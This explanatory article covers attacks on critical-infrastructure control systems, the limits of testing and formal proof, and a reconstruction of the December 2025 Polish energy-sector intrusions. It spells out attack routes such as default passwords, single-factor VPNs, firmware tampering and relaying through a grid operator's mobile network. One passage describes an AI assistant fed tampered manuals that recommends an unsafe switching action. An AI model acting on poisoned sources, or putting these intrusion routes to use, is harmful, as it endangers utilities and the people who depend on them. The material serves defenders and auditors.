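# How attackers exploit blind spots in automated critical infrastructure, and how to design for failure

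## How automated infrastructure is controlled, and what a blind spot is

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water works, pipelines, railways, hospitals and much of manufacturing. Computers do much of the minute-by-minute work in these systems, starting pumps, opening valves and tripping breakers, mostly without a human operator. Engineers call these computers and their networks operational technology (OT), as opposed to information technology (IT), the office machines that handle email, billing and records.

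Early OT ran on specialised hardware and had little contact with other networks. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), operators later adopted ordinary operating systems and network equipment, partly to connect plants to business systems and give engineers remote access. As a result, OT lost much of its separation from other networks.

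Attackers who want to do physical damage through a computer have to get a control system to do it. Control systems rely on assumptions, such as that sensor readings are accurate, that the controller is running the program the engineer loaded, and that nobody outside can reach the network. Attackers look for a false assumption that nothing in the system checks.

### One well, one tower, one doser

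A small town's waterworks has nearly all the parts of an automated infrastructure system. A pump lifts water from a well, a doser injects chlorine, and the water goes up into a tower, then flows to the houses by gravity. Nasby (2020) describes a real well of this kind in Ontario, with a 60-horsepower submersible pump that delivers about 35 litres a second, instruments for well level, pressure and flow, and an injection point for sodium hypochlorite, the source of the chlorine. For this example, we assume that the well feeds a tower that holds 500 cubic metres and that the town draws 15 litres a second on an ordinary afternoon.

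The control loop starts with a pressure sensor at the foot of the tower. The pressure rises with the height of the water above the sensor. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a device that links an outlying site to the rest of the system, sends the reading by radio to the well. Campbell Scientific, which sells equipment for rural water systems, describes this arrangement, in which a device at the well switches the pump on and off according to messages from the tower.

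The controller at the well receives a number and converts it, with a single multiplication, into an estimate of how much water the tower holds. A power grid needs state estimation, which means computing the condition of the whole system from many imperfect measurements.

The controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or breakers. It might start the pump when the tower falls to 40 percent full and stop it at 90 percent. The motor starter that carries out these commands is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. With the pump running, the tower gains 20 litres a second and takes about three and a half hours to fill from 40 to 90 percent.

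The chlorine needs its own rule because the dose has to follow the flow. Modern Pumping Today's *cloud-based SCADA* describes how the small city of White Deer wanted this done, using an example of three wells that pump 100, 200 and 300 gallons a minute. If only the two smaller wells run, the flow is half the maximum, so the chlorine is injected at half its maximum rate. This method measures only the flow of water, so the resulting chlorine level isn't measured unless there is an analyser downstream.

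The layer above this is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that gathers data from many sites and sends commands to them. In NIST's example, it polls field devices at fixed intervals, such as every five seconds or every minute, and can send them new set points, the target values for the process. The operator monitors the process on a display called the human-machine interface (HMI), but the control loop can run without this display. *CyPhERS* (2023), a paper on telling attacks from faults, uses a water system with eight tanks and four PLCs. The PLCs take the levels and flows they need directly and send readings to the SCADA workstation separately. The operator therefore sees a copy of the readings, which can differ from the values the PLCs use to control the pumps.

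Some plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate controller whose only function is to shut the process down when it passes set limits. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, so a failure of the ordinary controls does not disable it, though NIST notes that some newer designs exchange data with those controls. These systems are typical of chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants. A town's water works is more likely to have a simpler safeguard, a float switch near the top of the tower that cuts power to the pump.

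Bulusu (2025), in *SoK* (the initials stand for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), writes the loop as three equations, where k counts the time steps:

- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))
- y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))
- u(k) = π(x̂(k), r(k))

At the water works, x is the true volume in the tower, u the command to the pump, w the town's demand, y the gauge reading, v the gauge's noise, x̂ the estimated volume and r the start and stop marks. The function f calculates the next volume by adding what the pump supplies to the present volume and subtracting what the town takes. The third equation matters most because it shows that the pump responds to the estimated volume x̂, not the true volume x.

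Defending such a control loop differs from defending office computers. An office computer lasts three to five years, while NIST puts the life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. Office computers can restart with little notice, but OT operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Many OT devices lack the memory for added security software, and some have no encryption, error logging or password protection. Both the vendor and the plant need to test software updates, so known flaws stay unpatched for longer.

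### Fault, error, failure and blind spot

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose sediment blocks the tower gauge and its reading sticks at 85 percent. The sediment is the fault. The error is the 85 percent that stays in the PLC's memory while the tower drains past 60 percent and then 50. The failure comes when the tower runs dry and the taps stop. If a technician clears the gauge that morning, the error disappears and no failure follows, as with many errors. The word "judged" leaves room for argument, because an investigator might blame either the sediment or the designer who relied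 on one gauge.

A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. Avizienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm, and they treat an attack as a malicious external fault. Bulusu instead defines a fault as a deviation in a signal, an error as a deviation in the estimated state, and a failure as the breach of a safety or mission limit. Under these definitions, a flaw that has not yet disturbed any signal is not a fault. The older definitions suit a defender better because they include dormant flaws, which are worth finding before an input activates them.

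A blind spot is a condition that matters to safety but that the system does not measure, represent or check. Flow-paced dosing with no analyser leaves the chlorine in the water unmeasured. A PLC that stores the last level it received, but not when it received it, cannot represent a dead radio link, so the tower appears to stay at 70 percent. A waterworks may record pump flow, town demand and tower level for years without comparing them, although comparing them using f would expose a stuck gauge within hours.

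None of these has to involve a programming mistake. The software may do exactly what its specification requires, but the specification itself can be at fault. Avizienis and colleagues allow for this by judging failure against the system's purpose. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe a real case involving prepaid electricity meters. Customers bought tokens in a shop, and the designers of one system protected the value encoded on each token but not the tariff code. People could then produce tokens priced at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever.

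### Where an attacker can act

A list of devices is a poor guide to these openings. *Asset Inventory Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, includes a sample ranking for water utilities. It ranks chemical dosing systems high; online chlorine analysers, PLCs and RTUs medium; and operator workstations low. But a PLC controls the dosing system, and the analyser would reveal a wrong dose. The ranking came from a virtual exercise and can mislead until owners map their process dependencies. CISA left that mapping to the owners, who know their own plants.

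Bulusu classifies disturbances by their origin, the layer where they first appear, and their effect. The origin can be unintentional, adversarial, or "control-semantic", which means the software's model of the plant no longer matches the plant. The layer can be the physical process, sensors, estimator, controller, firmware or network. The effect can be corrupted values, disturbed timing, or a mismatch between model and plant. Here are five adversarial examples at the water works.

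| Where the attacker acts | Example | Layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | False level reading at the tower | Sensors | Value corruption |
| Logic | Wrong ratio of chlorine to flow in the PLC | Controller | Model mismatch |
| Path in | Delay of level messages on the radio link | Network | Timing perturbation |
| Learned parts | Doctored data that makes a demand forecast too low | Between sensors and estimator | Value corruption |
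| People | Forged notice that leads the operator to stop the pump | None; controller is nearest | Value corruption |

The last two rows fit the layers badly. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand so that the pump can run on cheap night-time power. Bulusu places such parts on the boundary between sensing and estimation. People have no layer. An operator who switches the pump to manual takes over the controller's job, so "controller" is the closest match, but that label doesn't show that the attacker targeted a person. The layers also omit actuators, which Bulusu has to add when classifying Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

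Machine-learning components and people can also fail together. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), another survey, describes a scenario in which a grid operator consults an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendor advisories. An attacker tampers with one of those sources without touching the control network. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator with too many alarms accepts it because it looks like normal procedure.

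The classification is most useful for showing that different origins can produce the same reading. A PLC may hold a value of 85 percent because sediment has jammed the gauge, because an intruder forged the value, or because a contractor fitted a gauge with a different range and nobody changed the scaling. Investigators may establish the origin afterwards, but the controller has to operate without that information.

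### How an attacker differs from chance

Engineers have long been good at designing for accidental faults. The signal that sets the chlorine feed rate at White Deer is an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A reading of zero is sent as 4 milliamps, so a cut wire, which carries no current, can't be mistaken for it. This doesn't protect against someone who deliberately supplies a steady 12 milliamps, because that is a valid reading in the middle of the range.

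Schneier (2001) writes in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* that reliable software has to survive random errors, while secure software faces an intelligent opponent who wants it to fail repeatedly, in the worst way and at the worst moment. Anderson and Needham call the first problem programming Murphy's computer and the second programming Satan's.

This undermines the usual way of calculating safety. Suppose the PLC fails to stop the pump at the upper mark once in a thousand times, and a backup controller also fails once in a thousand. Multiplying the two rates gives one overflow in a million fillings, but only if the controllers fail independently. Random hardware faults are mostly independent, and Avizienis and colleagues point out that duplicating identical equipment depends on that assumption. It no longer holds when an intruder can get into both controllers with one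 stolen login. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protections at once. SCADA systems usually have plenty of redundancy, but NIST notes that it may not be enough against a malicious attack.

Rarity also stops protecting a system when someone attacks it. According to Avizienis and colleagues, many of the flaws that survive in large software become active only under complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests. Suppose one such combination occurs in one polling cycle out of a million. At one cycle a minute, it would occur by chance about every two years. (Successive readings resemble each other, so real cycles are not independent, but the scale is about right.) An attacker who has worked out the combination and can send messages to the PLC can produce it deliberately and repeatedly. The one-in-a-million figure reflects only how often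 ordinary operation produces the condition, so years of running or testing without trouble give little reassurance against an attack.

An attacker who can see the tower's level can also choose when the pump stops. At a random moment the tower may well be nearly full, and at 90 percent it holds about eight hours of ordinary demand. The attacker can wait until the level nears 40 percent on an evening when the fire brigade has its hydrants open. At a total draw of 60 litres a second, the town then has less than an hour of water left.

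To produce a failure at will, an attacker needs access to the plant and knowledge of how it works. Bulusu notes, for instance, that forging measurements that get past a standard fault detector requires a working model of the system. Most intruders don't go to that trouble. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from people who stumbled on blunders in design or management. Once an intruder has access, designers should treat the chance of the rare failure as unknown, and certainly not as one in a million.

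Avizienis and colleagues hold that no system is ever totally safe or secure, and NIST treats incidents as inevitable. The question for the water works is therefore which harms remain possible after an attacker has taken control. Thapa and colleagues ask a similar question about who or what controls the outcome in a compromised system. Suppose an intruder controls every computer on the site, including the operator's display. The pump can still deliver at most about 35 litres a second. The tower can overflow only if no float switch wired directly to the motor cuts the power. The size of the hypochlorite tank and the top speed of the dosing pump limit how much chlorine can reach the town.

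## Judging a claim that a system cannot fail

At the water works, a float switch wired to the pump motor prevents an overflow even when an intruder controls every computer on the site. Suppose a supplier offers to replace it with a level trip, a small computer that does the same job, and promises that the trip fails at most once in 10,000 demands, or occasions when it has to act. The buyer needs to know what evidence could support that number and whether it would still hold with an attacker on the network. Suppliers can offer test results, a record of past service or a mathematical proof.

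### What a run of successful tests establishes

Assume that every demand has the same probability p of failure and that the demands are independent. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from this model. The chance that n demands in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n successes can ask how large p would have to be for such a clean run to be a one-in-twenty fluke:

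- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Bounding the level trip's failure probability at one in 10,000 per demand takes 30,000 demands without a failure. A test bench that simulates a full tower once a minute can run them in 500 hours, about three weeks, which is reasonable to ask of a supplier. Some regulators have been unwilling to trust software much beyond that bound. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites guidelines for the British nuclear industry that did not let anyone assume a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴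 per demand for safety-critical software.

Equipment that works continuously has to meet a failure rate per hour, which can be impractical to demonstrate by testing. Civil airliners have a target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Demonstrating that would take three divided by 10⁻⁹, or 3 billion, hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years. The target is sensible, since Littlewood and Strigini estimate that meeting it leaves roughly a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also mention a processor for urban trains with a limit of 10⁻¹² per hour.

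| Claimed limit | Failure-free testing needed | Time on one test rig |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² per demand | 300 demands | 5 hours, at one a minute |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 3 weeks, at one a minute |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |
| 10⁻¹² per hour | 3 trillion hours | 340 million years |

Butler and Finelli arrive at a longer time because their example sets a stricter limit, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At that rate, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear on average. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the wait to 114 years, but they note that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

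Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as testers removed six bugs. Extending that trend to the level the ten-hour mission requires, they estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

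Repairing the software also invalidates the count of successes. If the trip fails on demand 29,000 and the supplier patches it, the previous 28,999 successes came from the unpatched version. The patch may have introduced a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the new version except another long run without failure.

A supplier may point to years of good service instead. For someone with no prior opinion of the product, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after t₀ hours without failure, the probability of lasting another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A trip that has worked for one year therefore has an even chance of working for another, and its chance of surviving falls below 95 percent after only 19 days. A good record for the supplier's development method doesn't add much either. If all ten previous products succeeded, similar reasoning puts the eleventh's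 chance of success at 11 in 12. To conclude more, the buyer needs strong reasons for trust from outside the record.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### Why the bound lapses against an attacker

The probability p depends on the trip and on the inputs it receives. If q(i) is the probability that the trip receives input i in ordinary operation, then p is the sum of q(i) over all inputs on which the trip fails. Tests estimate p only if the tester draws inputs in the same proportions as real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knows how to transfer a reliability figure from one environment to another.

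A failure probability estimated from random tests no longer applies when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose the trip accepts level messages over the network, and each message carries a 32-bit number. Exactly one of the 4.3 billion possible values freezes the program. The chance of hitting that value in 30,000 random tests is about 7 in a million, so the trip almost certainly passes. The resulting bound of 10⁻⁴ on the failure probability is correct for random inputs, and even far too cautious. But someone who has taken the program apart and found the value can send it every time, which makes the failure probability 1.

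Large programs can contain many rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Testers can also send hostile inputs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. Fuzzing is good at finding flaws, but it doesn't give a 3/n bound on attacks, because an adaptive attacker studies a defence and designs the attack against it rather than drawing inputs from a fixed distribution.

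A failure also counts only if the tester notices it. According to the AI company Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules about how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. If a PLC injects chlorine at twice the intended ratio, nothing crashes, so a test that looks only for crashes passes.

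### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof can cover inputs that no tester thought of. Engineers write a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, and a mathematical description of how the program behaves. They then prove that the program meets the specification for every input in some range, and a separate program called a proof checker verifies each step. For the tower, they might prove that the PLC switches the pump off at every level reading from 90 to 100 percent, so an attacker could not find a reading in that range that leaves the pump on.

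The theorem covers only the gauge reading, though, not the actual water level, which is what matters to the town. If the gauge sticks at 85 percent while the pump runs, the PLC never receives a reading of 90, so the tower overflows even though the theorem is still true.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof may contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the product, not to the real product. The first problem is now much smaller. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, verified checker will reject it.

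The second problem is still there, because a checker takes the premises of a theorem as given. A proof about a plant controller can have at least four:

- The specification expresses what people actually want.
- The processor behaves as its formal description states.
- The compiler, which translates source code into machine code, translates it faithfully.
- The environment, including the operating system, the network and the sensors, behaves as the model assumes.

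For a long time, cost kept such proofs rare. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a kernel with 8,700 lines of C code. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and keeps other programs apart. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. Such a kernel is useful in a plant because it can stop a hijacked web page on a controller from overwriting the pump logic on the same controller. A proof about C code still assumes the compiler is correct, unless a further proof covers the machine code.

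In HACMS, a US defence research programme, engineers applied formal verification to drones. Bulusu's survey, which includes HACMS, lists four structural gaps in the field, one of which is mismatches between formal models and firmware, the software built into a device. The survey's general examples show how a premise can fail even when the proof contains no mistake. A controller may be provably stable at an assumed sampling rate, but if another task on the same computer overruns, the readings arrive late and the proof no longer applies. A new payload changes how a drone responds to its controls, so settings that suited the old payload can make the drone unstable. Bulusu adds that such faults often escape testing before deployment, so testing and proof can miss the same fault.

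### Where verified systems have failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. All three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, had machine-checked proofs, but reading and testing the code revealed 16 bugs, many with serious consequences such as crashed servers.

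The bugs lay in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer, which connects a verified program to its surroundings, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Faria (2017), *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The team found none in the verified protocols, despite spending more than eight months searching specifically for protocol bugs. The lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain that a specification can promise too little or too much, for instance about whether the system carries out a request at most once. At a water works, a specification without that promise would allow the doser to inject twice when the network resends a command.

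A more recent case is lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes removed the proofs and had an AI agent attack the code with more than 105 million fuzzing runs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the support code that every Lean program runs on.

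The agent also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers. Nobody had verified that part, and when a header gave an impossibly large file size, the code tried to reserve memory for it. The compression theorem could not have prevented this because it covers only files that the program itself has compressed, and an attacker can send other files.

These results are good evidence that proof works on the parts of a system where people applied it. Attackers can also learn from them to skip the verified core and start with the message parser, the runtime and the specification.

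### What AI has changed

Proofs take much less work to produce now that AI models can write them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

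The number of libraries makes the result sound broader than it is. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern 239 entry points, which are the places where fuzzing programs feed input into a library. Written out, one of these theorems has roughly this form: for every input under 64 megabytes, this compiled test program, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. (An assertion is a check that the programmer wrote into the code.)

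That claim may not cover a plant that runs on one of these libraries, because the plant's software may call a function that the test program never reaches, or run on a different processor. A program can also exit normally and still give a wrong answer, for example by always reporting that a tower is half full. Proofs of this kind therefore don't rule out most logic bugs.

Within that scope, the proofs are real progress. They cover compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a much more widely used processor family than RISC-V. Other proofs establish more than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol for the unmodified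 machine code of its reference implementation. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description.

The checker reads the 6.5 million lines, but no checker can judge whether the 26,000 lines are right, so people have to. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, model and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but observes that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A buyer who hears the phrase should therefore ask to see the theorem that was proved.

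### Guaranteed safety and its premises

A proof can be useful without covering everything. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, which also comes from a company that sells verification, argues that if AI can automate proof, defenders may no longer have to race to patch one vulnerability after another. This matters more for plants than for offices because plants patch so slowly, and if a proof removes a kind of flaw before delivery, nobody has to fix it in the field.

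*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) extends the idea from programs to their effects on the world. Its framework is meant for AI systems but suits any controller. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification states the property people want, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the model. The world model need not be complete, but it should include every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

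The tower is simple enough to try this on. Let the specification be that the volume never exceeds 500 cubic metres. For the world model, assume that:

- the pump delivers at most 35 litres a second and stops promptly on command;
- the town may draw any amount, including nothing;
- the gauge may read up to 5 percentage points too low;
- the latest level message may be up to 10 minutes old.

The PLC stops the pump at a reading of 90 percent, when the tower may actually be 95 percent full, or 475 cubic metres. In 10 minutes the pump can add at most 21 more. The volume therefore never passes 496 cubic metres, whatever the town does, even if an attacker shuts every valve in the distribution network to provoke an overflow. No amount of testing could show that this limit holds for everything the town might do.

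An attacker who blocks the radio link for an hour breaks the last assumption. The designer can repair this by making the PLC stop the pump whenever the latest message is more than 10 minutes old, so the PLC now enforces what the model only assumed. (It needs a trustworthy way to tell the age of a message.)

An attacker who forges the gauge reading is harder to deal with. If the model allows the reading to be anything, no program that relies on the gauge and ever runs the pump can meet the specification. The failed proof shows that the guarantee needs something outside the program, such as the float switch. A program that never runs the pump does meet the specification, even though it leaves the town without water, because the designer forgot to include the town's need for water in the specification.

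A town's tower has a world model that fits on one line, but a power grid, or a plant in which a learned component predicts how the process will respond, has a more complex one. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that learn to predict the consequences of actions, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety. Errors can enter through observations, memory, planning or execution, and they can persist when the model updates itself.

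*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning models that people can also analyse formally, with a measurable error between the learned model and its simplified symbolic version. This would help, but if the error is estimated from sampled experience, the estimate has the same limits as testing, because it describes only the sampled conditions and an attacker looks for others.

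None of this amounts to infallibility, and a short inequality shows why. Let A be the statement that all the premises of a proof are true. Then:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure | A) + P(A is false)

A complete proof rules out failure while its assumptions hold, but it doesn't change the chance that an assumption is false. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious estimate that counts every violation of an assumption as a failure. If careful reviewers see a one in 1,000 chance that the specification omits something important, they can't certify a failure probability of one in a billion, however long the supplier's proof is. When an attacker can deliberately make an assumption false, the probability of that happening has no fixed value, so the designer has to enforce the assumption or check it while the plant runs.

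### Questions to put to a claimed failure rate

- What counts as a failure, and is the rate per demand, per hour or per mission? A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and the same limit per ten-hour mission differ by a factor of ten.
- How many demands or hours has this exact version completed without a failure? Divide three by that number. If the claimed rate is lower than the result, ask where the rest of the confidence comes from.
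- Did anyone obtain the rate by multiplying the rates of two devices? If so, ask what could disable both.
- Who chose the test inputs, and do they resemble what this site will send?
- How did the testers recognise a failure? If they looked only for crashes, they counted wrong answers as successes.
- If there is a proof, what is the theorem in one sentence, with its limits on input size, processor and operating system? Does it cover source code or machine code?
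- Who wrote the specification, and has someone who runs the process read it?
- Which premises could a person with a stolen login make false, and what would notice?
- If the claimed rate is wrong, what physically limits the damage?

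## Comparing the system as designed with the system as installed

Designers make the assumptions behind a guarantee before the system is installed. During installation, a contractor may leave a security feature off to save time or connect a spare port to make maintenance easier, and the drawings may never be updated. An assumption audit compares the design with the equipment on site.

### How to run an assumption audit

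Start by listing every protection the design relies on. Drawings and contracts mention some of them. To find the rest, ask the people who run the plant why a particular attack would fail, because an answer such as "nobody outside can reach that network" may not appear in any document. Then go to the equipment and find out four things about each protection:

- Is it present?
- Is it switched on?
- Is it set correctly?
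- Does anyone check it, and when did they last do so?

At the water works, a contractor may have fitted a float sensor that reports to the PLC instead of a float switch that cuts the pump motor's power. If there is a switch, an electrician may have bypassed it during a repair and forgotten to reconnect it, or it may hang higher than the tower's overflow pipe. Nobody can know whether the switch works until someone lifts it by hand and checks that the pump stops.

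The next step is to trace every path into the control network. The reviewer draws each network as a point and each device that touches two networks as a line between them. The diagram includes the line even if the device's settings block traffic, because someone with administrator rights on the device can change those settings. Any chain of lines from the Internet to a PLC is a path in.

At the water works, the office network and the radio link to the tower are obvious places to look. The chlorine supplier might also have fitted a modem to the doser to learn when its tank needs refilling. The drawing should include that modem and whatever the supplier's own network connects to.

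For each gap, reviewers should record what an attacker could do with it and which check would have revealed it. Some checks can crash old equipment by sending it unusual traffic, so reviewers should run those on a spare unit or during a planned outage.

The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 make a good worked example because CERT Polska, one of Poland's three national computer security incident response teams, published a detailed account of how the victims had set up their equipment.

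### Thirty wind and solar sites

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation that usually has no staff. An RTU links the substation to the grid operator, the company that runs the regional distribution grid. The site also has an HMI, protection relays that detect and isolate electrical faults, and small converters that connect older serial equipment to the network. A firewall separates this equipment from the Internet and provides a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection through which maintenance staff can log in remotely.

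CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, covers attacks on at least 30 such sites. At every one, the VPN login was open to the Internet and accepted a password without a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The attackers later reset the firewalls to factory settings, so no complete logs survived to show how they first got in. In the past, some of the firewalls had known flaws for long periods, including flaws that let an outsider run code on them. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen login could have given the attackers access to many of them.

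Many of the sites had divided their networks into segments, a standard way to contain an intruder. This didn't help, because the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall that controlled access to the segments.

Default passwords then gave the attackers access to most of the equipment. They logged in to Hitachi RTUs with a default account and loaded corrupted firmware, which made the devices restart repeatedly. On Mikronika RTUs, the default login gave them full control, and they erased the files. They reset the serial converters, changed the passwords and assigned unreachable network addresses so that repairs would take longer. In two cases they also disabled protection relays through a default account. The relays would have disabled that account automatically if the installer had followed the manufacturer's recommendations.

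The Hitachi RTUs show why an audit needs all four questions. A manufacturer can sign its firmware digitally, and a device that verifies the signature will reject an altered file. Hitachi had introduced this check, but three of the four firmware versions that CERT Polska found at the sites were too old to include it. The fourth included it, but someone had to switch it on, and nobody had. Switching it on might not have been enough, because attackers could bypass the check through a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a later version than any at the sites. A buyer who asked the supplier whether the RTU could verify signed firmware might well have been told that it could.

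There is some direct evidence that changing a password made a difference. On some HMI computers the password from the original installation still worked, and the attackers used it to get in and destroy data. Other HMI computers had different passwords, which the same attackers tried and failed to break, and those computers were not damaged. CERT Polska doesn't give the number of computers in each group.

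The automated part of the attack went through the devices in each network segment in order of address and stopped if it failed on one. A single device with a changed password may therefore have protected the devices after it. Designers cannot rely on this, since an attacker could easily correct the flaw.

Once the RTUs failed, the grid operator lost communication with the sites and could no longer control them remotely. The turbines and solar panels kept generating. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, but that losing the output of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

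### The large heat and power plant

On the same day, the attackers tried to destroy data at a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They again got in through a VPN that didn't require a second factor. As another barrier, the plant's design made remote users go through intermediate computers, called jump hosts, to reach other systems. But the VPN page stored some users' jump host logins, so an attacker who had one of those users' VPN passwords didn't need another password. After stealing administrator accounts, the attackers could move freely among the plant's computers.

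They then distributed a wiper, a program that destroys files. The antivirus software did not recognise it. The plant also used endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that monitors what programs do on each computer. This EDR relied on canary files, which trigger an alert when any program starts to change them. When the wiper started to change these files, the EDR stopped it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. ESET, which makes the EDR, reports that the attackers rebuilt the wiper twice that day and probably failed each time.

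The attackers started one server from a different operating system, where the EDR could not stop them, and overwrote parts of the server's disks. Many RTUs also lack the memory to run the EDR.

Signs of an intrusion at the plant date back to March 2025, and the EDR detected a likely attempt to steal passwords months before the wiper attack. CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same attackers were behind the earlier activity. Still, an audit of a monitoring tool should check who reads its alerts and whether that person has the authority to act on them.

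### From a wind farm into a second plant

At about seven that morning, a steam turbine stopped at a smaller heat and power plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 residents. The plant's process water treatment system also stopped. Maintenance work was under way, so the plant assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and it reported the event to CERT Polska for information only. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks and investigated the event as a possible cyberattack.

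CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes how investigators worked backwards from the stopped turbine over more than three months. Logs at the plant pointed to a PLC with a built-in mobile modem, but the attackers had damaged it, and a laboratory could not recover any data. The investigators first suspected that someone had left the PLC open to the Internet, but ruled this out. They then learned that its SIM card belonged to a private mobile network, a part of a mobile phone network reserved for one organisation's devices. The grid operator managed this network and used it to communicate with remote sites.

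This is the route they reconstructed:

1. The attackers logged in to a wind farm's network through its firewall.
2. There they found a mobile router, which carried data between the farm's RTU and the grid operator.
3. They logged in to the router and used it as a relay into the private mobile network.
4. From 18 December they searched that network for other devices and found the PLC at the heat and power plant.
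5. The PLC offered its administration page to the mobile network and still had its default password. The attackers logged in and apparently switched on a remote access service that is off by default.
6. They used the PLC as a relay into the plant's control network and explored it for a week.
7. On 29 December, according to plant staff, they put PLCs into stop mode and locked them with a password. This stopped the turbine and the water treatment.

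Some of these steps are inferences. The mobile company's logs show which devices communicated and when, and CERT Polska concluded from them that the attackers "most likely" used the router and the PLC as relays. The evidence for the router logins is firmer because the router's old software kept a record of events even after the attackers reset it to erase their traces.

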